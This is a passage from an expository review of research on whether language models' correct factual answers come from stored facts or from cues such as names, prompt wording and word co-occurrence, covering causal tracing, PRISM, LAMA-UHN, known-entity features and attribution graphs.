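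But a successful edit, like a trace, cannot show whether the weights supply a fact about the subject or a general tendency. Suppose a model has no record of the invented novelist Elin Sandmark and gives her birthplace as Sweden because of her surname. ROME could still write "Norway" for her key. The model would then answer "Norway" to many phrasings of the question, while its answers for other Swedish-sounding names stayed the same. The edit would look as successful as one that replaced a memorized birthplace, even though the model had no association specific to Sandmark until the researchers added one.

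## Correct answers from names, prompts and word associations

A model that places Elin Sandmark in Sweden only because of her surname gives a heuristic answer, one based on a surface cue instead of a stored fact. The cue can be the sound of a name, the wording of the prompt, or a word that often appears near the subject in the training text.

Heuristic answers differ from guesswork, which is Saynova and colleagues' term for factual answers given without confidence. Guesses tend to change when the question is rephrased, but an answer based on a name can be as confident and stable as a recalled one because the name stays the same in every phrasing.

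Such answers also differ from those reached by sound inference. Suppose the weights don't store where Sandmark was born, but do store that she started school in Uppsala and that her parents never lived abroad. A model that concluded "Sweden" from this would be using facts about her, and different facts would have led it to a different answer. A model that relied on her surname would answer "Sweden" whatever her life had been like.

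### How often a name rule is right

An invented test shows why accuracy alone cannot tell these apart. It asks whether each of 1,000 people was born in Sweden.

| | Born in Sweden | Born elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish-sounding name | 180 | 20 |
| Any other name | 20 | 780 |

A model with no information about these people answers "yes" whenever the name sounds Swedish. It answers correctly for 180 of the 200 people with such names (90%) and for 960 of all 1,000 people (96%). A model that ignored names, had memorized 960 of the birthplaces and was wrong about the other 40 would get the same score.

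The rule is wrong about the 20 people with Swedish-sounding names who were born elsewhere and the 20 people born in Sweden whose names sound foreign. A random sample of 50 people includes only two of these 40 on average, and about one sample in eight includes none, so anyone testing for the rule has to include them deliberately.

The exceptions also help when a model mixes recall with the rule. Suppose it recalls the true birthplace for a share $q$ of the people with Swedish-sounding names and uses the rule for the rest. Its accuracy is $q + 0.9(1-q)$ on all 200 people, but $q$ on the 20 born elsewhere. If $q$ is 0.5, the model scores 95% on the full group and 50% on the exceptions. The second figure estimates recall directly if the exceptions' birthplaces are as easy to memorize as everyone else's. They may be easier, since writers are more likely to mention a birthplace that would surprise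 the reader.

Real names vary in how much they reveal about nationality. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) used 75,345 names from 99 nationalities, with at most 800 per nationality. A simple classifier using only short strings of letters chose the right nationality 48% of the time and ranked it in its top five 71% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini reached 78% with its best prompt. Inoshita credits the difference to the language model's world knowledge, which could include knowledge of some of the people named. No method could be perfect, because a name like "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

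### Removing the helpful names

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, describe a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. The contestant answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT gave the same two answers. It also answered "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "English" for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

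To measure how much such cues contributed to BERT's score on LAMA, the researchers removed questions with two filters. The first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The second filter removed questions whose answers BERT could guess from part of a person's name. It applied to seven kinds of question about birthplace, place of death, nationality and language. The researchers gave BERT each part of a name separately and asked, for instance, in which language "Jean" is a common name. They deleted a question if its right answer was among BERT's top three replies for either part. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

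The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over relations. E-BERT-replace is a version of BERT-base that receives a vector for the person or thing in place of its name. The researchers computed these vectors separately, using Wikipedia.

| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | E-BERT-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| After the first filter | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
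| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

BERT-base lost nearly a third of its score. The drop is unlikely to have occurred simply because the deleted questions were easier, for instance because they concerned famous people and products, since a system without access to the names scored almost as well on the remaining questions as on the full set (last column).

Most of the loss came from the first filter, which removed questions that contained their own answers, rather than from the filter for foreign-sounding names. The average understates the second filter's effect on the seven kinds of question it covered, because it also includes the kinds it didn't cover. BERT also didn't necessarily answer the deleted questions from the name. It may have memorized that Marais spoke French and also associated "Jean" with French. The filter removes questions for which a correct answer is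 poor evidence of a stored fact, whether or not BERT has stored the fact.

### Answers that come from the prompt

Even when a subject's name doesn't hint at the answer, other cues may. In LAMA, a few answers are correct for many subjects. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a program could score 22.0% on average by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, without reading the subject. BERT-large scored 30.4%.

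Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but every answer equally frequent within a relation. BERT's answers hardly spread out to match, although they should have if BERT were retrieving facts. The table shows how much of each dataset the five most common answers cover.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Five most common BERT answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
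| BERT's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

They then hid the subject, leaving a prompt of the form "[blank] was born in [blank]", and compared BERT's predictions for the second blank with its predictions for full prompts. The correlation between the two distributions was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. The researchers call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt suggests a set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences which one BERT predicts.

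Prompt bias also means that a prompt with higher accuracy is not necessarily better at retrieving stored facts. For the relation between a person and their place of work, "used to work in" gave 11.0% accuracy, while "was born in" gave 40.3%. The second prompt describes the wrong relation, but the answers it favors happen to match the dataset's more closely.

These results describe BERT's answers as a whole better than they explain any one answer. Two distributions can look alike even if the subject determines many of the individual answers. On WIKI-UNI, a program that always gave the most common answer would be right only 1.7% of the time, so BERT's 16.5% accuracy must come largely from the subject. Some of that may be recall, and some may come from names that contain the answer, like "Fiat Multipla". Accuracy may have fallen from 30.4% partly because a dataset with equally frequent answers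 includes more obscure places and people, and BERT had less text about these to learn from.

### Words that occur together

A model that adds up evidence from the subject and from the type of answer might also choose the word of the right type that appeared most often near the subject, such as "Princeton" for Einstein's birthplace. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much such word counts influence 32 models of the BERT family. These models were trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which were available for counting.

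A simple comparison would be misleading, because true facts also make words occur together. Paris appears near France partly because it is the French capital. Elazar and colleagues therefore added prompts that call for the same type of answer but a different one, such as "is not the capital of" in place of "is the capital of". They paired each subject's most frequent companion with its second most frequent, and compared how often the model predicted each. To adjust for the number of times the words occurred together, they sorted the counts into five ranges and averaged over them:

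$$P(\hat{O} \mid do(S)) = \sum_{c} P(\hat{O} \mid S, c)\,P(c)$$

Here $\hat{O}$ means that the model predicts the word in question, $S$ is true when that word is the one that appears most often with the subject, and $c$ is the range of the count. The effect is the difference between this probability when $S$ is true and when it is false. The researchers made similar estimates for words that often appear with the prompt and for sentences that appeared word for word in the training text. The table gives all three effects in percentage points.

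| Model | Exact sentence in training text | Word frequent with the prompt | Word frequent with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained BERTs, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

Exact repetition mattered least in all of these models. The effects differed greatly between relations. Across the 25 retrained models, the effect of the word that appeared most often with the subject was 57.7 points for manufacturers but only 1.9 for birthplaces. Poerner and colleagues also found the answer inside the name most often for manufacturers, so part of that effect could come from the name itself. A small effect doesn't imply recall, since a model may have used some other cue or learned nothing about the subject.

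The estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the word counts and the predictions, and nobody can check this assumption from the data. Some altered prompts also differ from the originals only by the word "not". A model that answers "France" to "Paris is not the capital of" may be overlooking the negation rather than following word counts.

### Two-step questions

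A model may be able to answer a question that combines two facts without recalling either one. It could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by retrieving John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono, but it could also have learned to associate "Imagine" with Ono directly. Similarly, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might correctly answer the United States simply because she is American.

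Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, wrote 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and looked for shortcuts by leaving out parts of each question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they discarded the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions across the six models they tested. The discarded questions may have been a much larger share of those a model answered correctly, because it could produce the right answer to all of them, while the full set included many it got wrong.

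For the remaining questions, they tested whether the hidden state at the end of "Imagine" carried the middle item. They copied the state into another prompt that asked for a description of it, and checked whether the model named Lennon. This worked for 46% to 75% of the questions that the models had answered correctly, but also for 41% to 78% of those they had failed despite knowing both facts separately. Carrying the middle item is therefore not enough for a correct answer, and the researchers suggest that it often appears too late, after the layers that could have used it. When they copied a later state back into an earlier layer, up to 66% of the failures turned into correct answers, though this counts a question as solved if any of many pairs of layers worked.

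Other research suggests that models can link the first and last items in a multi-step question directly, without using the fact in between. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a study that traced failures of model editing to neurons that encode such links. If editing changes the middle fact, a model that skips it will keep giving the old answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that this kind of memorization is widespread in modern models.

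Using invented facts in a two-step question rules out a learned association between the first item and the last, since no training text can connect them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o, after training on invented facts, failed to combine two of them without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

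*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason in small models trained from scratch. The models learned all the individual facts and learned to combine some of them. They could then answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as a second step during training, but otherwise stayed near chance. For a single fact, the lower layers found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into an output word and could not look up a second fact when a two-step question required one.

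Models can also fail when the prompt supplies every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave birth years, three said which people were born in the same year, and the last asked a question that required combining two of these facts. No model with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from random guessing, although the largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no unrelated text.

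Larger models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, linked facts through numbers, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" Technetium is element 43, and George de Hevesy won the prize for 1943. Hardly any text would mention technetium and de Hevesy together because of this link, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The Claude and Gemini scores include a gain from adding meaningless filler after the question; without it, Gemini scored 46%. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

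A correct answer to such a question is much better evidence of stored facts than a correct answer in LAMA, because the obvious cues don't point to the correct answer. It shows that a model can recall and combine facts, but not that it does so when there is an easier way to reach the answer.

### Names in current models

Few studies have measured how much helpful names still matter in large current models, and the known tests of LAMA-UHN used models from around 2019. The nearest recent evidence comes from a labeling task. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about people and asked for each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. The models had to use only the text, and could reply that the text did not settle the matter. Some texts gave no relevant information, such as one saying that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps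 a small vegetable garden.

Each text appeared with the name of one of 995 public figures and with control names, some of which shared the figure's first name or surname. When given the figure's name, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in an occupation in 17.0% of cases, an age bracket in 14.9% and a country in 6.8%, and 98.6% of these labels were true of the figure. Control names that shared only a first name or surname with the figure produced no such labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave none for any name, but all three models often inferred gender from names despite the instructions.

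BERT used a surname as a clue to a person's language, while GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the identity of a particular person. This gives some support to the view that current models recall facts about well-known people. But the models were allowed to abstain, whereas someone asking about a birthplace usually expects an answer. GPT-4.1-mini readily inferred nationalities when Inoshita asked for them, so a newer model could still guess from a name when it can't recall the fact.

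Fame offers another indirect test, because a rule that guesses from the name alone should work as well for obscure people as for famous ones. According to *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy rises with how often the training text mentions a person or thing under any of its names. For the standard form of a name, this total predicts accuracy better than the frequency of that form alone. The pattern fits recall, but also word associations, which grow stronger with repetition too.

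*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by only about 1%. The names belonged to people mentioned as context for a question about something else, so the result provides little evidence about questions in which the name is the subject.

### Is a name a good reason for an answer?

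A person's name is real evidence of where they were born. In the invented test, 200 of the 1,000 people were born in Sweden. Of those 200, 180 have Swedish-sounding names, compared with 20 of the other 800, so a Swedish-sounding name raises the probability of a Swedish birthplace from 20% to 90%. "Sweden" is therefore a good guess for a stranger named Lindgren, and it seems unfair to call that answer lucky when it is right nine times out of ten. Elazar and colleagues accept that a good model should make educated guesses about facts that never appeared in its training data, for instance by inferring from Enrico Fermi's name that he was born in Italy.

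Their objection concerns facts that did appear in the training data. A model trained on text that states where Fermi was born could still guess the answer from his name. Such guesses are usually right, but only because most people fit the pattern their names suggest. Guessing from names gave the right answer for Jean Marais and the wrong one for Daniel Ceccaldi, and the method has no way to distinguish the two cases.

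Both sides can be right, because one judges the answer as an estimate and the other judges it as evidence of what the model has stored. The estimate is reasonable, given no other information, if the model's confidence is close to 90%, but not if the model is nearly certain. The answer shows only that the model has stored a generalization about names in its weights. It doesn't rest on a stored fact about the person.

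An answer can draw on a name without being heuristic. Suppose the name favors Sweden as the birthplace by 9 to 1, while a faint memory, independent of the name, favors a birthplace outside Sweden by 4 to 1. Together they favor Sweden by 9 to 4, so "Sweden" is still the better answer. A clear memory that favored another country by 100 to 1 should reverse it. A model that weighed both would change its answer as the memory grew stronger, but a model that used only the name would not. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives an example of a model following the name alone. The prompt stated that a man named Li Wei lived in Russia, but Mistral-7B, a small model, still followed the cultural association of his name.

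## Telling recall from heuristics by looking inside the model

A model may compute a recalled answer differently from one it guesses from a name, even when the two look the same. If the difference is reliable, a researcher could use it to tell whether a single correct answer was recalled or guessed.

Saynova and colleagues tested whether causal tracing picks up such a difference. Their method, PRISM, sorts a model's predictions by three criteria:

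- The prediction completes a fact. The prompt supplies a subject and a relation, and the model predicts something of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace.
- The model is confident, which means that the prediction is among its top three for at least five phrasings of the prompt.
- The prediction doesn't depend on heuristics. The model has probably memorized the fact, and no surface cue points to the answer.

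A prediction that fails the first criterion is ordinary text prediction, one that fails the second is guesswork, and one that fails only the third is heuristic recall. A prediction that meets all three is exact fact recall. Different models memorize different facts, so the researchers built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL and for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

| Scenario | Subjects | Example from GPT-2 XL | Number of examples (GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B) |
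|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prediction | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" | 1,000 for each model |
| Guesswork | Little-known subjects from LAMA | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (in fact Berlin) | 3,282, 2,917, 2,822 |
| Heuristic recall | Invented people, towns, bands and so on | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": "Ukraine" | 8,352, 8,414, 9,224 |
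| Exact fact recall | Well-known subjects from LAMA | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" | 1,322, 5,481, 5,995 |

For ordinary text prediction, the researchers cut off Wikipedia sentences after ten words and dropped any that continued with a number or a capital letter, since the next word might then complete a fact. The other three sets cover seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work. The researchers counted an example as guesswork if the model made the prediction for only one phrasing and the subject's Wikipedia page had few visitors.

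Three filters were used to detect cues. Two were adapted from the LAMA-UHN filters and flagged answers that the subject's name contained or suggested. The third replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and flagged the prediction if the model still ranked it in the top ten. A prediction counted as heuristic recall if it was confident, was about an invented subject, and had exactly one kind of cue. It counted as exact fact recall if it was confident and correct, was about a subject with many page views, and had no cue.

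The researchers also applied the filters to 1,209 CounterFact statements from earlier tracing work, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They flagged 510, of which 335 had a cue in the prompt, 155 had one in the name, and 20 had both. In another check, they found that 365 statements concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized much about them. Only about 478 statements had a well-known subject and no detected cue.

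Some of the statements were unsuitable. One prompt ended "plays the sport of ice", which makes "hockey" the likely answer whoever the player is. Eight contained the word "not". One of these said that Louis Bonaparte's language "is not the language of the", and the model's answer "French" was counted as correct. For 22 statements, adding noise to the subject made the recorded answer more likely.

As with LAMA-UHN, a flag shows only that a cue was available. Of the 510 flagged statements, 338 concerned well-known subjects, so the model may also have memorized many of those facts. The flags therefore don't mean that heuristics produced 42% of the answers in the original experiment.

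### Tracing the four scenarios

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 examples of each scenario and measured what share of the lost probability each restoration recovered. Only exact fact recall showed the clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For ordinary text prediction and guesswork, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. No position stood out for heuristic recall, although the last subject token mattered more than in ordinary text prediction. Both Llama models gave similar results.

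The researchers then traced a mixture of 330 examples of exact recall, 340 of heuristic recall and 330 of guesswork. The familiar peak reappeared, even though two thirds of the examples came from scenarios that don't show it. For example, if restoring the middle MLP outputs recovered 50% of the lost probability in exact recall but only 10% in each of the others, an equal mixture would average about 23%, which would still look like a peak. Averages of raw probabilities are even more misleading because they give more weight to high-probability answers, and exact recall dominated them in this mixture.

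The mixture shows that the original average would look much the same whether recall produced all the answers or only a third of them. It doesn't prove that earlier studies averaged over different processes, and Saynova and colleagues don't claim it does.

Attention knockout also separated the scenarios. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text prediction. It made little difference for heuristic recall. This makes sense when the cue is in the prompt, and in those cases the probability even rose. When the cue is in the name, the answer should depend on the name, so it is odd that the probability fell only slightly. Information about the name may have reached the other words in earlier layers, before the block took effect. The researchers say explaining the small effects would take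 further analysis.

To test whether the scenario behind a single answer could be identified from its trace, they trained a neural network with one layer of 50 neurons. Its inputs were the tracing effects at the first and last subject tokens and at the end of the prompt. It identified the right scenario for about 73% of the test examples for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the ordinary text prediction scenario, which is easy to recognize. The next table shows how the network classified the 250 test examples of exact and heuristic recall for two of the models.

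| Model and true scenario | Classified as exact recall | Classified as heuristic recall | Classified as something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, exact recall | 180 | 52 | 18 |
| GPT-2 XL, heuristic recall | 28 | 184 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B, exact recall | 218 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B, heuristic recall | 23 | 165 | 62 |

For GPT-2 XL, the network misclassified about one in five cases of exact recall as heuristics. GPT-2 XL's exact-recall set contains only 191 facts, each phrased several ways, so phrasings of the same fact probably appeared in both the training and test examples. The true error rate may therefore be higher.

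### Recall or familiarity

The two sets differ in their subjects as well as in how the model reached its answers. Every subject in the heuristic set is invented, so none of those answers is correct about a real person, while the subjects in the exact-recall set are all real and fairly well known. The traces might therefore differ because the model recognizes Thomas Ong but not Serok Nuvrome, whatever it then uses to answer. Neither set includes the most important case, a real, familiar person whose name also suggests the right country. The filters removed such people from the exact-recall set, and the heuristic set used only invented names.

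Models represent whether a name is familiar at the same position in the prompt where tracing finds its early peak. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features (directions in a model's hidden states) in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They called a basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong.

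Some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively at the end of known names, and others at the end of unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of subject. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-name feature was active on "Yellow Submarine" and an unknown-name feature on "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then changed the features' strength by adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state $x$:

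$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, even one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These interventions were strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

The features also affected the attention heads that extract attributes. These heads attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known subjects. Familiarity could therefore produce part of the difference that PRISM found. A model that recognizes a name may extract more information from the end of it, and some of that information may be a cue rather than a stored fact. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't establish what the model has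 stored, because it may have guessed some attributes of a "known" subject.

The filters are another weakness, since 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident predictions about invented subjects passed all of them. It linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. A real person's name could give away an answer in the same way without triggering a filter. Saynova and colleagues limited this risk by requiring exact-recall examples to have well-known subjects, but popularity is only a rough sign that a model has memorized a particular fact.

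The main traces used the examples in each set whose answers had the highest probability. When the researchers used examples with low-probability answers, the end of the prompt mattered more. They suggest that their test of confidence may be too crude, or that models process the two kinds of example differently. Either way, a classifier trained on traces may partly be detecting how probable the answer is.

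### False answers that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that many false answers also show the internal pattern, which suggests that the pattern doesn't mark the retrieval of a true fact. The researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They chose these relations partly because the answers are hard to guess from surface patterns.

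They divided false answers into two kinds. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading link to the subject, such as giving Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that texts often mention alongside him. An unassociated hallucination has little to do with the subject. For example, a model with no stored facts about Brenda Johnston might give her birthplace as Portland.

To sort the answers, they blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. A false answer counted as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. LLaMA-3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

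This procedure guarantees some resemblance between correct answers and associated hallucinations, since it selects false answers that depend heavily on the subject. The researchers acknowledge this and also use other measurements. Corrupting the hidden states for the subject, or the state at the end of the prompt, affected associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers. At layer 25 of LLaMA-3, the states at the end of the prompt had an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely vectors point the same way) of about 0.2 within each of these two groups, compared with about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. The states for correct answers and associated hallucinations overlapped almost completely.

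As a result, detectors did well on one kind of false answer and poorly on the other. The table gives the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | LLaMA-3, unassociated | LLaMA-3, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
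| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Training LLaMA-3 to refuse had a similar limit. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of the associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new associated ones.

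Associated hallucinations were more common for better-known subjects. Among the least-known subjects, 94% of LLaMA-3's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the best-known, the figures were 34% and 14%, so almost three in ten false answers about them had the internal profile of a correct answer.

The apparent signature of recall therefore indicates that the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, but not necessarily the fact the prompt calls for. A model that had stored only a link between Einstein and Princeton, for example, might name Princeton correctly as the place he died and wrongly as the place he was born, using nearly the same computation. There is still a little separation between right and wrong answers, since 0.69 is better than chance. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found only slight differences between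 correct and incorrect recall. In answers several tokens long, the later tokens typically need fewer layers than the first, and this pattern changed only a little when the recalled fact was wrong.

These results don't contradict PRISM's, because PRISM's exact-recall set included only correct answers and so couldn't have revealed false ones with the same trace. But the new results do show that a trace alone isn't enough to establish that an answer rests on the right fact.

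### Answers from memory and answers from the prompt

One way to reduce the problem of familiarity is to use only subjects that the model learned about in training. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built a collection called Fakepedia by taking facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and having a language model write paragraphs that contradict them. A paragraph might describe the Eiffel Tower as a landmark of Rome. A model that then places the tower in Rome must have used the paragraph, while one that places it in Paris has relied on what it learned in training.

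Models differed greatly in which source their answers followed. In a multiple-choice test with no instruction to rely on the paragraph, Mistral 7B gave the paragraph's answer 90% of the time, while Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 Turbo did so 1% of the time.

For GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the researchers ran a version of causal tracing that replaces the subject with special non-text tokens instead of adding noise. They restored all layers at one token at once, which is much faster but can't show which layer matters. MLP outputs at the last subject token had a larger effect when the models ignored the paragraph. A classifier using 18 tracing measurements distinguished the two kinds of answer with 92.8% accuracy for GPT-2 XL, on a balanced set where chance is 50%. The MLP effect at the last subject token was its most useful input.

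Familiarity with the subject is unlikely to explain this result, so it is better evidence than PRISM's that the early MLP site reflects the source of an answer. But the study compares answers drawn from the paragraph with answers drawn from the model's weights, and the latter can rest on either a fact or a heuristic. A model that ignored a false paragraph about Lindgren and answered "Sweden" because of her name would still be using its weights. The study also counts any answer other than the paragraph's as ungrounded, including a wrong one such as "Naples" for the Eiffel Tower.

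One could also look for signs of the model's confidence. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's uncertainty comes from the same parts of the network as its answers. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They collected 32 answers to each question, then trained a probe on the last layer to predict what share would be correct. They call the probe's output the probability that "I know".

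They then ran causal tracing and compared how much each restored state brought back the right answer and the probe's confidence. With $m$ for the probability of the right answer and $p$ for the probe's output, they predicted that both would recover in the same proportion:

$$\frac{\hat{m}_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

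If restoring a state brings the probe's output halfway back to its clean value, for instance, the answer's probability should also recover halfway. On questions adapted from CounterFact, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation between restored states in most cases. When the researchers removed single layers, changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the fit was looser.

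Some overlap was to be expected, because the probe reads the last layer, after the model has nearly finished computing the answer. But the finding suggests that confidence is not an independent check on recall. One of the study's examples asks for the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, a former prime minister of Malaysia. The states that restored the right answer were almost the same as those that restored the probe's confidence. His name suggests the answer, so a guess from the name could have relied on the same states and produced the same confidence.

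### Two routes to Austin

The experiments so far compare groups of answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced the steps behind individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features contribute to one another and to the answer. The imitation is imperfect, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

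One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph contained a two-step path: features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favor "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut, and both routes supported the correct answer in the same run. PRISM's separate sets leave out this situation.

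The interventions supported the two-step path. Suppressing the Dallas features led the model to name other state capitals, while suppressing the features that lead it to name a capital made it answer with something else. The researchers had also found features for California, using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they activated these and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

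The swap is good evidence that the model used the middle step, because a direct route from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to produce Sacramento. It doesn't show that the step was necessary, since the new California features may have outweighed a shortcut that still favored Austin. Testing whether the shortcut was enough by itself would require switching off the two-step path without adding support for another capital. Suppression in these experiments also did more than remove features, since it set them to a negative multiple of their normal strength.

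Lindsey and colleagues also found features for familiar names, similar to those Ferrando and colleagues found. Features that favor declining to answer were active by default whenever a user asked something, but features for known names and answers suppressed them. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for known names and answers were weakly active in this case, and the model declined when the researchers substantially suppressed them. Familiarity with Karpathy was thus enough for the model to answer, even though it had apparently not retrieved any paper of his.

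Attribution graphs come closest to separating two routes within a single correct answer, but the evidence comes from selected cases. The researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these studies shows whether a correct answer about a familiar person whose name hints at the answer comes from the name or from a stored fact. To test this, researchers would need questions that the model answers correctly about real people it recognizes, with both the stored fact and the name cue available. They would then remove the fact alone, the cue alone, and both together.

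| Fact removed | Cue removed | Both removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer changes | The fact produced the answer |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | Answer changes | The cue produced the answer |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer changes | Either was enough |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needed both |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer stays | Something else supports the answer |

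The case in the third row may be common. Suppose "Sweden" would trail its strongest rival by 1 point if the model had neither source, the cue from Lindgren's name adds 2 points, and the stored birthplace adds 3. "Sweden" then leads by 4 points in a normal run, by 1 without the birthplace, and by 2 without the cue. Removing only the birthplace would leave the answer unchanged, so the birthplace would seem not to matter, although it contributed more than the cue. Researchers should therefore measure changes in the scores as well as changes in the answer.

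Removing a fact cleanly is the hardest part. Existing methods for making a model forget often change the wrong weights, so controlling what the model learns would be more reliable. Researchers could train several copies of a small model on the same text, but for some copies delete every statement that gives or implies Lindgren's birthplace, including where she grew up. To remove the cue her name gives, they could replace it throughout the text with one that doesn't suggest any country. Making neither change, either one, or both gives four versions of each person, and assigning people to versions at random would keep fame from distorting the comparison.

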